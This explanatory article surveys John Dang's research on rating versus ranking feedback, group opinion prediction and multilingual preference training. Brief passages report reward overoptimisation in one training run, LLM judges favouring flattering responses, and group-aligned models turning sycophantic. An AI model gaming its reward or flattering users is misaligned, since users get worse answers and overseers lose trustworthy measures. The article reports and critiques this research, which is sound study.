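# John Dang's research on aligning language models to different groups and languages

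## Who is John Dang, and what does preference feedback measure?

John Dang is a machine learning researcher who works on the alignment of large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Aligning a model means training it so that its answers fit what people want, usually with a large set of judgements about which answers are better. Dang and his co-authors study what these judgements capture and whose they are. He has co-written a paper presenting a method for predicting a group's opinions from a few examples, a study of preference training across many languages, and reports on the Aya and Command A models of the Canadian AI company Cohere.

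On his homepage, Dang lists a BS (March 2022) and an MS (December 2023) in computer science from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where he did research in Aditya Grover's machine intelligence group. The Org's directory profile, *John Dang*, dates his work at Cohere from January 2024. He joined the company's research lab, Cohere For AI (later renamed Cohere Labs), where Ahmet Üstün and Sara Hooker advised him. On the homepage, which dates from that period, he says his research is motivated by two questions, where current alignment methods fall short and how researchers could better align models with human values such as helpfulness, harmlessness and fairness.

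By February 2026, Dang was posting about the launch of Adaption Labs, a San Francisco start-up, as a member of its team. Hooker founded the company with Sudip Roy, formerly Cohere's senior director of inference, according to BetaKit's *Ex-Cohere execs Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy unveil new AI startup*. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, described its aim as models that keep learning and adjust to the task at hand without expensive retraining. Neither report mentions Dang. One line of the company's work changes how a model behaves while it answers, without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. Its AutoScientist product uses a more conventional method and automates fine-tuning, as Mozilla Ventures' *Adaption aims big with AutoScientist* explains. The company's project closest to Dang's earlier papers is a 2026 pilot with AI Singapore. According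 to the company's own count, reported in AI Engineer's *AI model training and adaptive data*, the pilot produced about 750,000 training samples in five Southeast Asian languages or regional variants within a month.

### From judgements to a better model

Preference training usually starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned to follow instructions, using examples of instructions with good answers. The developers give this model a set of instructions and sample several responses to each one. Annotators then either rate each response on its own, say from 1 to 7, or compare two responses and pick the better one. Researchers call the second method ranking.

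Nobody can keep a human judge on call for every answer a model will ever give. So the developers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate the judgements: it takes an instruction and a response and returns a score. For rankings, the standard training loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where x is the instruction, y₁ the response the annotator preferred, y₂ the one the annotator rejected, r the reward model's score, and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the preferred response scores one unit higher, σ comes to 0.73 and the loss to 0.31. If it scores one unit lower, the loss is 1.31. Training therefore pushes preferred responses above rejected ones. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, which means the annotator's choice carries no information about how much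 better the winner was, and a pair that the annotator calls equal is no use at all. Ratings allow something simpler. The developers rescale them to lie between 0 and 1 and train the reward model to reproduce the number, with the squared error as the loss.

A finished reward model is commonly used in two ways. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. When the reward model is trained on human judgements, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In best-of-n, the unchanged language model writes n responses to the instruction, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This requires generating n times as much text for each answer, but it is easy to run and study, since any gain must come from the reward model's choice.

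To test whether this training helped, developers compare the new model's responses with a reference model's on instructions that neither training stage used. The new model's win-rate is the share of comparisons it wins. If only wins count, a model can have a win-rate under 50% and still win more often than it loses. For example, a model that wins 40 of 100 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 30 has a win-rate of 40%, or 55% if each tie counts as half a win. The judge can be a person, but because people are slow and cost money, developers now often use another language model, called an LLM judge.

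### Two ways of asking, two sets of answers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether rating and ranking give the same information. For example, if an annotator gives response A a 5 and response B a 4, would the same annotator pick A when shown both? Hritik Bansal was first author of the paper, which came out of Grover's group and appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024.

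Bansal and colleagues gathered about 5,200 instructions and had Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, write five responses to each. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then produced 24,600 ratings from 1 to 7 and 46,500 rankings. Crowd workers supplied another 6,000 judgements, too few to train on, so the researchers used them only for analysis. GPT-3.5 and the crowd workers used the same guidelines, which covered accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. The researchers then converted each pair of ratings into an implied ranking and compared it with the direct one.

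The two methods disagreed in 59.4% of the human comparisons and 58% of GPT-3.5's. (The paper's introduction has these two figures the wrong way round; its results table settles the matter.) That sounds like chaos, but "disagree" covers two quite different situations, and the same table allows a split:

| Ratings against rankings | Humans (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
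| Ratings tie, ranking picks a winner | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Ranking ties, ratings pick a winner | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

A small share of the conflicts are outright reversals. In most, one method produced a tie where the other produced a winner. Ties arise easily on a seven-point scale when about 80% of the responses score above 4, as they did here.

Still, when both methods produced a winner, the winners differed in 34% of the human cases and 38% of the GPT-3.5 cases, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. Ties also inflate the agreement. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same totals would match by chance in 33% of the human pairs and 38% of the GPT-3.5 pairs, so the table's agreement rates of 40.6% and 42% are only a little better than chance.

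The headline number probably overstates how much of this comes from the method of asking. The human ratings and the human rankings came from two separate groups of 13 crowd workers, so differences between people are mixed in with differences between methods. People also disagree a good deal when the method is the same. When Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth annotator's rankings with the majority of three others, the match was 62.7%, with half credit where only one side called a tie. GPT-3.5 scored 60.5% on the same test, so it matched the majority about as well as one more crowd worker did, though neither figure is high. People's own choices also change over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response in 68% of them. This rose to 73.9% where they had first called one response much better, and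 fell to 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

The order of the responses complicates GPT-3.5's rankings. Its prompt offered two options and no tie. Bansal and colleagues asked about every pair twice, once in each order, and recorded "equal" whenever the model preferred a different response the second time, which happened in 47.1% of pairs. They call this hedging, but a preference that changes with the order doesn't clearly show that the model considers the responses equally good.

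There is some evidence that the feedback method has a real effect beyond noise. Bansal and colleagues also had annotators rate two responses while seeing both. These ratings conflicted with the ones given to single responses in 58% of 500 comparisons, so seeing a rival answer may matter more than whether the annotator gives a rating or a choice. The annotators' written explanations also support this. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that followed a long list of rules, and both responses broke the rules. Annotators who saw the two together mostly chose the livelier one, and one of them called the other "kind of boring in comparison". Annotators who saw one response at a time checked the rules and gave the lively response a 2 and the dull one a 4. The paper's abstract makes the opposite generalisation, that raters favour dense responses and rankers favour accuracy. The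 examples are too few to establish either pattern. The data do support the claim that conflicts are more common when the responses are close in quality. Where both methods agreed on a winner, the human ratings of the two responses differed by 1.58 points on average, compared with 1.28 where the methods picked opposite winners.

### What this does to a win-rate

Bansal and colleagues next trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B. They compared the picks with responses by DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 553 new instructions, counting ties as half a win. When human judges ranked the responses, the ranking-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win-rate more, from 33.9% to 45.1%, compared with 39.2% for the rating-trained one.

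When human judges evaluated by rating instead, the ranking-trained version lost its lead. The rating-trained version beat plain Alpaca by 5 points, and the ranking-trained version beat it by about 4.

Bansal and colleagues use the term "evaluation inconsistency" to mean that each way of evaluating favours the model trained with the same kind of feedback. This slightly overstates the human results, where the gap between the two versions under ratings is 0.7 points, or about four instructions out of 553, well within what chance could produce. The human data show that a large advantage under one method disappeared under the other. The reversal is clearer when GPT-3.5 is the judge. With a different reward model, RoBERTa-Large, the ranking-trained version won 47.3% to 43.9% under rankings and lost 42.0% to 47.7% under ratings. The pattern also held when they converted the ratings into rankings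 before training, so the difference in loss functions does not explain it.

This applies to every result reported as a win-rate, including those in Dang's later work on multilingual preference training. A result such as "Model A beats model B 55% of the time" depends on the two models, the reference, the judge, the rule for ties and how the question is asked. If developers use pairwise judgements for both training and testing, some of the measured gain may be specific to that way of judging. They could check this with little extra effort by running a second test with ratings.

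### Later findings on ratings and rankings

The problem is smaller in models newer than GPT-3.5, but it hasn't gone away. Bansal and colleagues found that GPT-4 contradicted itself in 50% of comparisons. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found conflicts between scores and comparisons in 23% of cases with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, although they had balanced their test set across quality levels, which should leave fewer near-ties. They attribute the conflicts to the coarse scale, because responses of different quality can get the same score when there are only five points. When they had the judge use a finer scale and averaged the scores, weighted by the probability it assigned to each, the conflicts fell to 15%. A coarse scale can hide many differences in quality. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama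 model scored the better response strictly higher in only 50.1% of pairs, but higher or equal in 92.6%.

When two methods conflict, researchers need an outside standard of quality to tell which is right, and several have since found one.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used GPT-5 as the judge and existing reference scores as the standard. Scoring each response separately produced ties in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs, compared with 3.9% for direct comparison. Where the separate scores tied but the reference scores did not, direct comparison picked the better response 78.5% of the time. In choosing between two responses, separate scoring achieved 21% of the possible improvement over a random pick, and direct comparison achieved 61%. Both figures are inflated because about 500 of the pairs were easy by design, and the advantage of direct comparison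 did not always hold in stricter tests with four candidates.

Human experts show the same tendency. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising attorneys assess legal work that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. When the attorneys chose between pairs, their rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match. When they scored the work against a rubric, a detailed list of criteria, the correlation was 0.15 and the task took more than twice as long. A rubric differs from an overall mark out of seven, but the result matters for current practice because developers increasingly build training rewards from rubrics.

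In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoided the confound in Bansal and colleagues' human data by having the same 15 experts both rate and compare Chinese paintings. The experts agreed with one another more when comparing paintings than when rating them (0.795 against 0.697, where 1 is full agreement), and the difference remained after Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgements. Ratings were still useful because comparisons alone cannot show whether the best painting in a set is any good.

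Comparisons are therefore more sensitive than ratings, but they are also more sensitive to differences in style. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took responses that an LLM judge had rejected and rewrote them to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing the content. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared responses directly and in 9% when it scored them. When the two responses were designed to be equal in quality, the judges' scores tied 85 to 93% of the time, while their pairwise choices tied in fewer than 8% of cases and tended to favour the embellished response. The low sensitivity that hurts ratings so much in Landesberg's test protects them here. Which method is better depends on whether the responses differ mostly in substance or in style, and a developer who has just trained a model on pairwise preferences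 has some reason to worry about style.

Inconsistent judging affects a win-rate less than it affects single verdicts, because a win-rate averages over hundreds of them. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that, for LLM judges, the close pairs that dominate measures of inconsistency often matter least for ranking models correctly. That is reassuring when one model is far ahead of another, but much less so when the gap is a few points.

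Much of Dang's later evidence depends on LLM judges, so it also matters whether they are reliable outside English. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares an LLM judge with one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese, on roughly 100 samples per language. Agreement was about the same in all three languages. When neither the judge nor the speaker called a tie, they picked the same winner 88 to 93% of the time, so nearly all the disagreement was over what counts as a tie. But results from three volunteers in three well-resourced languages are weak evidence that such judges can be trusted in languages with far less training text.

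## Can a model learn a group's opinions from a few survey answers?

A reward model trained on everybody's judgements learns roughly what the average annotator likes. That works well enough where people mostly agree, such as on whether an answer is accurate. But an average describes hardly anyone's opinion on whether the US should admit more or fewer legal immigrants, and a model's default answer will be closer to some groups' opinions than to others'. Researchers call attempts to fit models to these differing views "pluralistic alignment".

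One remedy is to fine-tune a separate model for each group. This quickly gets expensive because every group needs its own training run and a large set of judgements, and most groups have little data. Describing the group in the prompt avoids almost all of this expense but had done little to bring models closer to the group's real survey answers.

Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization* (published at ICLR in 2024), trained one small model on the survey answers of many groups so that it could predict a new group's opinions from 15 or 20 examples. The method's abbreviation, GPO, is easily confused with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the "group" is a batch of responses to one prompt. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, argue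 that GRPO favours dominant preferences over minority ones, and they correct for this by comparing each reward with past rewards from people with similar preferences.

### How GPO works

A survey question with four options gives four data points per group, one for each option. In each point, x is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the question together with that option, and y is the share of the group that chose it. GPO computes the embedding by running this text through the base language model and averaging the model's internal vectors over all the tokens (the word fragments the model reads). The base model's weights never change.

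Training then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a training group at random.
2. Split its questions at random into context and targets, keeping all the options of a question together.
3. Give a small transformer (the type of neural network that language models use) the context points with their shares, and the target points with a zero where the share should be.
4. Have the transformer predict the missing shares, and adjust its weights so that the true shares become more probable.

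In symbols, training maximises

L(θ) = E[ Σ log p( yᵢ | x₁…xₙ, y₁…yₘ ) ], summed over i = m+1, …, n

where θ stands for the transformer's weights, n is the number of points the group has, and the first m of them are the context. E is the average over random groups and random values of m. (The paper's pseudocode has "minimize" here, which is a slip of sign.) Because the group changes from step to step, memorising one group's opinions doesn't help much. The transformer has to learn how answers go together, such as what a group's views on gun laws suggest about its views on climate change. A new group's answers then go in as context, and predictions come out with no further training.

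Zhao, Dang and Grover changed the standard transformer in two ways. Transformers normally use positional encodings, numbers that mark each item's place in the sequence, because word order matters in a sentence. The order of survey answers doesn't matter, so GPO leaves these encodings out. GPO also combines each x and y into a single item, because without positional encodings the transformer couldn't tell which share belonged to which option if they were separate.

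The other change is to attention, the mechanism through which a transformer uses one item when it processes another. In GPO, context points attend to one another, but target points attend only to the context. Each prediction therefore depends only on the known answers and its own question, not on the other questions in the batch. On the country surveys described below, the two changes together raised GPO's score by 0.02 to 0.04 over a standard transformer.

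The trained module gives a number for any prompt and response, so a developer could use it as a reward model, either for best-of-n sampling or in reinforcement learning. With pairwise feedback, the module would compare every pair among the n responses (28 pairs for eight responses) and choose the response that wins most often. Zhao, Dang and Grover only outline these uses in an appendix, and their experiments test how well the module predicts survey answers.

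### Reading an alignment score

The paper's alignment score measures how close a predicted distribution of opinions is to the group's real one. For ordered answers, it uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move multiplied by the number of steps it moves.

Suppose a question has four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all". The group's real shares are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the prediction is 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Correcting the prediction means moving 0.1 from the third answer to the first, which is two steps away, so the distance is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The largest possible distance on a four-answer scale is 3, so the score is 1 − 0.2/3 = 0.93. The final figure is the average score over all the questions. The answers in the country surveys often have no natural order, so there the score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores order.

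A score of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks, because a uniform guess of 0.25 for every option would score 0.77 on the same question. Uniform guesses do even better on real data. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) reports average distances on the main US data set, with the same 22 groups, of 0.178 for uniform guesses and 0.031 between the survey and a random resample of its own respondents. If both papers normalise the distance in the same way, these figures correspond to alignment scores of about 0.82 and 0.97, so useful methods would score within a range only about 0.15 wide.

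### The experiments

Zhao, Dang and Grover took their US data from OpinionQA, which draws on Pew Research Center polls. They used 500 contentious questions and 22 groups, defined by traits such as party, income, race and religion. They also used 2,554 questions and 14 countries from GlobalOpinionQA, a similar collection of international surveys. They trained on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested on the rest, with Alpaca-7B or Llama2-13B-chat as the base model. They used 15 examples from each test group with Alpaca and 20 with Llama2.

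The simplest baselines were a uniform guess, the base model alone, a prompt describing the group, and a prompt with example answers. Two others trained a separate model for each group, either by fine-tuning the language model or by fitting a reward model. The baseline most similar to GPO was in-context fine-tuning, which trains the language model itself to use example answers across many groups.

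GPO outperformed the other methods on both data sets, with an average gain of 7.1% over in-context fine-tuning on OpinionQA and 8.4% over the second-best method on GlobalOpinionQA. With Alpaca on OpinionQA, its score rose from 0.920 to 0.946 as the number of training groups grew. A 7% gain at that level is about 0.06, which is substantial because it is two-fifths of the difference between the scores of a uniform guess and a resampled survey. In-context fine-tuning also took about 4.7 times as long to train as GPO. The country result is based on few cases, though, because only about three countries remained for testing when 80% were used for training.

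Putting example answers in the prompt made the base models less accurate than giving them no information about the group. Telling GPO who the group was also lowered its score, from 0.946 to 0.926 in the largest training split. Zhao, Dang and Grover suspect that GPO's small transformer, unlike a language model, lacks the background knowledge to interpret descriptions such as "Hindu" or "Republican".

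They also tried GPO on individuals, because people in the same group often disagree. They took 100 respondents from each of 15 surveys on different topics, and used 12 of each person's answers to predict another 18. GPO was more accurate than the other methods across the 15 topics.

### What the surveys leave open

For a group, each "example" is a poll result, the share of members who chose each option. To use GPO for a new group, someone must first survey a reasonable sample of its members on about 15 questions. *Whom to Query for What* (2026) addresses this burden with a method that chooses both the questions and the people to ask over several rounds.

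A larger gap in the evidence is that the paper describes holding out groups for testing, but not questions. Every group answers the same questions, so GPO was apparently trained on other groups' answers to the ones it must predict for a new group. A much simpler method could use the same information by predicting the average of those answers, but the paper doesn't include this baseline.

GPO's lead over in-context fine-tuning still holds, because both methods learned from other groups' answers. The prompting and per-group methods did not use those answers. Zhao, Dang and Grover show cases where the prediction changes with the group. On a climate change question, for example, GPO correctly raised the share of one answer for Hindus. But a few examples aren't enough to show how much of a score of 0.92 or 0.95 comes from the new group's own answers.

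Later studies of survey prediction put more emphasis on simple baselines. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares language models with four simple baselines, including the most common answer to each question. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) tested three recent models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and found that they did not always beat a method based on how similar the questions are in meaning.

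Zhao, Dang and Grover acknowledge two other limits. All their data are in English, even for countries such as Egypt and Japan, and the language of a survey may affect the result. The questions are also multiple choice, and predicting that 40% of a group would pick an option is very different from writing an answer that its members would like.

### GPO on chat preferences

Other researchers have since tested GPO on people's choices between chatbot responses, where it did much worse. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) used two datasets, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, filtered to favour cases where personal taste matters. GPO picked the response the user preferred in 54% to 58% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. An ordinary reward model given no information about the individual user scored 62% to 71%.

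*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same result on the same data, with GPO at 57% to 59% and the ordinary reward model at 63% to 71%. The paper's own method did better than both, at 65% to 73%. It uses a language model to write a description of the user and a list of scoring criteria from the user's past choices before it scores the responses.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPO, because the ordinary reward model trained on far more data, which *SynthesizeMe* gives as the reason for that model's success. The kind of question probably matters too. Chat users share many preferences, such as a liking for clear and useful answers, and a model can predict many of their choices from those alone, whereas OpinionQA's questions were chosen because groups disagree about them. GPO's one small success was on PRISM, where it beat prompts describing the user's demographics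 by 0.3 to 2.4 points at all three model sizes. This suggests that a person's past choices predict their preferences better than their age or religion does.

In *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), GPO with an 8-billion-parameter base model scored 9 points higher than the ordinary reward model on lifestyle questions, 7 points higher on society and culture, and about the same on the arts. With a 3-billion-parameter base model, it scored 5 to 8 points lower in all three areas. But the data contain only one query per user, so GPO had no earlier choices to learn from. The results therefore provide little evidence about few-shot prediction, the task GPO is meant for.

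Pairwise choices may also be poor examples to learn from. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, proved that a simple transformer can still mispredict some new people's choices after infinitely many examples. If someone already picks the shorter response nearly every time, a stronger preference for brevity barely changes their choices, and the transformer's fixed linear formula can't correct for this effect for everyone. Sun and colleagues add response times, which carry information about the strength of a preference. Their proof covers a one-layer transformer, while GPO has six layers and, in its survey experiments, learns from the share of a group that chose each answer. The proof would therefore apply, if at all, to the pairwise version of GPO that Zhao, Dang and Grover proposed but didn't test.

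These accuracy figures don't measure whether people like the text a personalised model writes. *FSPO* (2025) describes a study that comes closer to measuring this. Participants labelled a fixed set of response pairs, and the researchers then evaluated the personalised model's responses to new questions against a baseline's.

### Later methods for predicting surveys

*PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) uses GPO's transformer and training objective without pooling the data. Each group trains a copy of the model on its own answers and sends only the updated weights to a central server, which averages them. On the international surveys, this version scored about 4% higher than ordinary GPO on new groups. Srewa and colleagues also report that it converged 46% faster, but this compares 634 rounds with 1,180 epochs, and each round included six epochs of training for each group. Counted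 in epochs, the new version did about three times as much training, which may explain some of its higher score.

Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the language model itself instead of using a separate module, training it on 3,229 questions from Pew polls outside OpinionQA. Their model needs only a description of the group. On OpinionQA, its average distance was 0.094 to 0.106, depending on the base model, compared with 0.138 for the best prompt. These distances correspond to alignment scores of 0.89 to 0.91, a little below GPO's, but the task was harder because the model got no answers from the group and had not trained on the test questions.

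*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses no survey answers. Its method divides a country into demographic groups using public statistics, has a language model write several viewpoints for each group, and averages the resulting answers. On GlobalOpinionQA, its average distance from the real answers was 0.27 to 0.29 across 131 countries. GPO's scores of about 0.80 to 0.82 in the architecture comparison imply a distance of about 0.18 to 0.20, though on only 14 countries. The two tests are too different for a close comparison, but real answers from the group still seem useful when they are available.

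### Should a model adopt a group's opinions?

The main argument for aligning a model to a particular group is that a model trained on pooled feedback already leans towards some people's opinions, and the people it fits badly have no say in that. Zhao, Dang and Grover hope that group alignment will make models more useful and inclusive. In their ethics statement, they also warn that GPO would reproduce a group's harmful preferences as readily as any others, and that a model tailored to a group could help someone persuade its members to do something unethical.

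Suh and colleagues want to help pollsters try out questions before a full survey, and an accurate forecast of a prejudiced answer is useful for that purpose. The same forecast becomes a problem when a developer uses it as a reward in training and the model starts to argue for the prejudice.

Another objection is that opinions vary within a group. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, found that Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common way of training directly on preferred and rejected responses, failed to reproduce this variation. GPO is less prone to this failure because it predicts the whole distribution of opinions. But a chatbot usually gives one answer, and if that is always the group's most popular one, the views of the minority within the group still go unrepresented. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) says that models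 of named groups should be checked for accuracy within each group and for whether they amplify stereotypes.

Zhao, Dang and Grover also called for research on what else changes when a model is aligned to a group. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) has since examined some of these changes in four small models, aligned to 13 US groups with DPO and other methods. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, DPO raised the rate at which a model chose its own group's answer from 29% to 41%. The fit improved for every group, but unequally. The models fitted Democrats better than Republicans before alignment, and the gap roughly doubled afterwards.

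The training also affected behaviour unrelated to the surveys. The researchers showed the models Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. After being aligned to Democrats, three of the four base models affirmed the writer more than before, and after being aligned to Republicans, all four affirmed the writer less, although the posts gave no clear sign of the writer's politics. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues did not test GPO, which does not change the base model's weights. A similar side effect could arise if a developer fine-tuned the model using GPO's predictions as a reward.

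## Does preference training in some languages improve others?

Most preference data is in English, and many languages have almost none. A developer who wants a better assistant in Turkish can pay for judgements in Turkish or hope that the benefits of training in English carry over. An earlier project, Okapi, gave models preference training in 26 languages other than English, one language at a time, but these models did worse than multilingual models with no preference training.

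Either preference training works poorly across many languages or Okapi's data was poor. Okapi's instructions were translated from English, and its models' responses were translated back into English before ChatGPT ranked them. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) suspected that the data was the problem. Dang was first author of the study, which came from Cohere For AI and appeared at EMNLP, a language-processing conference. The team started from Aya 23, an open 8-billion-parameter model that covers 23 languages and had no preference training.

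### Using translations as bad examples

The team took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations, and machine-translated them into Aya 23's other 22 languages. Two Cohere models then answered each prompt. Command R+, which Cohere had trained for multilingual use, answered in the prompt's language. Command, which works mainly in English, answered in English, and the team translated its response. A Cohere reward model then chose the better response in each pair, ranking the translated one lower 91% of the time.

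Translation leaves traces called translationese, such as phrasing that follows the source language too closely. A model that learns from translated text can pick up translationese. Here the translated text is nearly always the rejected example, so training should push the model away from it.

The drawback is that the preferred response is almost always the one that wasn't translated, and the two responses also come from different models. A model trained on these pairs might learn to write more natural Turkish, or it might learn to answer more like Command R+. The team could have separated these effects by comparing Command R+'s direct response with a translation of its own English response, but the paper reports no such test. It also doesn't measure translationese in the trained model's writing. *Do Large Language Models Have an English Accent?* (2025) points out that models writing directly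 in another language often follow English vocabulary and grammar, so even the preferred responses may contain some unnatural wording.

### DPO and RLOO

The study compared two training methods. DPO is an offline method, which means that it learns from a fixed set of response pairs. Its loss is

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

where y₊ is the preferred response to prompt x and y₋ the rejected one. π is the probability that the model now gives a response, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, and β is a constant, which the team set to 0.5. The formula has the same shape as the reward model's loss, with the change in a response's probability taking the place of its score.

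Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the expression inside σ becomes 0.5 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.69, and the loss falls to 0.41. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can also fall when both responses become less likely, provided the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

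RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) is an online method. The model writes new responses during training, and the reward model scores them. For k responses to one prompt, the update is

(1/k) Σᵢ [ R(yᵢ, x) − mean of R(yⱼ, x) over all j ≠ i ] ∇ log π(yᵢ|x)

R is the reward, and ∇ log π(yᵢ|x) is the direction in which to change the weights to make response yᵢ more likely. The part in square brackets, called the advantage, compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others.

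The team used two responses per prompt. If the responses score 0.9 and 0.3, their advantages are +0.6 and −0.6, so the update makes the first more likely and the second less likely. If both score 0.9, nothing changes. The full method also penalizes moving too far from the starting model, because a model trained to maximize reward without that penalty tends to become incoherent.

RLOO uses only the dataset's prompts, not its response pairs. Pairing direct responses with translated ones can therefore help explain DPO's results, but RLOO could learn to avoid translationese only if the reward model penalised it in Aya 23's own responses.

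### How much carries over

The team made four training sets. The first three contained 50,000 prompts each. One was in English only, one was split equally among English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese, and one was spread across all 23 languages, with about 2,200 per language. The fourth had 10,000 prompts in each of the 23 languages, or 230,000 in total.

For the main test, the trained models and the original Aya 23 answered 200 instructions in each language. GPT-4-Turbo picked the better response or rated them a tie. Because of the ties, the table also gives the margin (wins minus losses). All figures are percentages averaged over the 23 languages.

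| Training set | DPO: wins − losses | RLOO: wins − losses |
|---|---|---|
| English only, 50,000 prompts | 43.3 − 40.6 = +2.7 | 46.4 − 38.9 = +7.5 |
| 5 languages, 50,000 prompts | 43.8 − 39.1 = +4.7 | 54.4 − 35.8 = +18.6 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 47.0 − 37.1 = +9.9 | 54.0 − 38.0 = +16.0 |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 50.2 − 39.0 = +11.2 | 53.4 − 37.0 = +16.4 |

English-only training helped a little. With RLOO, training on five languages instead of one more than doubled the margin of wins over losses without adding any prompts, but increasing the number of languages to 23 brought no further gain. DPO improved more gradually. Its win-rate rose by 3.2 points with the largest dataset, but its losses rose too, so the margin grew by only 1.3 points.

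The clearest evidence of cross-lingual transfer comes from languages that were absent from preference training. With RLOO, the win-rate in these languages was 46.3% after English-only training and 54.9% after training in five languages, and the margin rose from 7.3 to 19.4 points. With DPO, the margin rose only from 2.0 to 3.8. (The first figure in each case covers 22 languages and the second covers 18.)

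The published averages imply an RLOO win-rate of about 53% in the five training languages, slightly below the 54.9% in the other 18. So most of what the model learned was not specific to a language. It may have learned general habits, such as answering the whole question, that it could already express in all 23 languages. The 18 languages were "unseen" only in preference training, since Aya 23 had already learned them before the experiment. The study doesn't show that preference training can help in a language the model barely knows.

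The results for English alone are less clear. RLOO's margin in English was 9 points after English-only training and 25 after training in five languages, which Dang and colleagues take as a sign that English benefits from multilingual data. They also argue that DPO is more prone to interference between languages, because its English win-rate fell from 52.0% to 44.5% as the 50,000 prompts were spread over more languages. But with only 200 comparisons, chance can easily move a margin by 13 points in either direction. The DPO model did beat the RLOO model in English, by 46.5% to 37.5%, when both were trained only on English.

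The benefit of adding training languages was clearer in summarisation, which the team tested in 15 languages. RLOO's win-rate rose from 58.0% with English-only training to 65.1% with five languages and 70.7% with 23. Longer answers might explain some of this, since LLM judges tend to favour them. The best RLOO model averaged 171 tokens, compared with 138 for the original Aya 23. But the best DPO model averaged 234 tokens and won much less often, so length can't be the whole explanation.

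### When more training made the model worse

Each run was meant to go through its dataset twice, and nearly every model performed best at the end of training. The exception was RLOO with 230,000 prompts, which got much worse after half a pass. Dang and colleagues suspect overoptimisation, in which a model finds responses that the reward model scores highly even though they aren't better. They suggest more languages and prompts gave the model more weaknesses in the reward model to exploit.

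A simpler explanation is the amount of training. The largest run began to fail about half a pass through its 230,000 prompts, or after about 115,000, while the smaller runs stopped after two passes through 50,000, or 100,000 in total. They might have failed too if they had continued. The 230,000-prompt result is also weak evidence about whether more data helps RLOO, because the best version of that model had trained for only slightly longer than the others.

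Preference training can also weaken skills that it doesn't target, but this effect, known as the alignment tax, was small here. On a multilingual version of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Aya 23 scored 48.2%, compared with 48.5% after DPO and 48.0% after RLOO. On school maths problems in seven languages, the average fell from 36.6% to 36.1% with DPO and 35.1% with RLOO. Scores in some languages changed more. With RLOO, for example, the Spanish maths score fell from 45.2% to 38.4%.

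### What the headline figures compare

The paper's abstract attributes win rates from two different models to "our preference-trained model". The 54.4% win rate against Aya 23 came from the RLOO model trained on five languages. The win rates of at least 69.5% against models from Google, Meta and Mistral came from the model trained on 230,000 prompts, which won 69.5% of comparisons with Gemma, 72.4% with Llama 3, 77.5% with Mistral and 53.4% with Aya 23. The paper also gives the five-language result as both 54.0% and 54.4%, and RLOO's largest advantage over DPO on unseen languages as both 8.3 and 11.6 points. The tables support the higher figure in each case.

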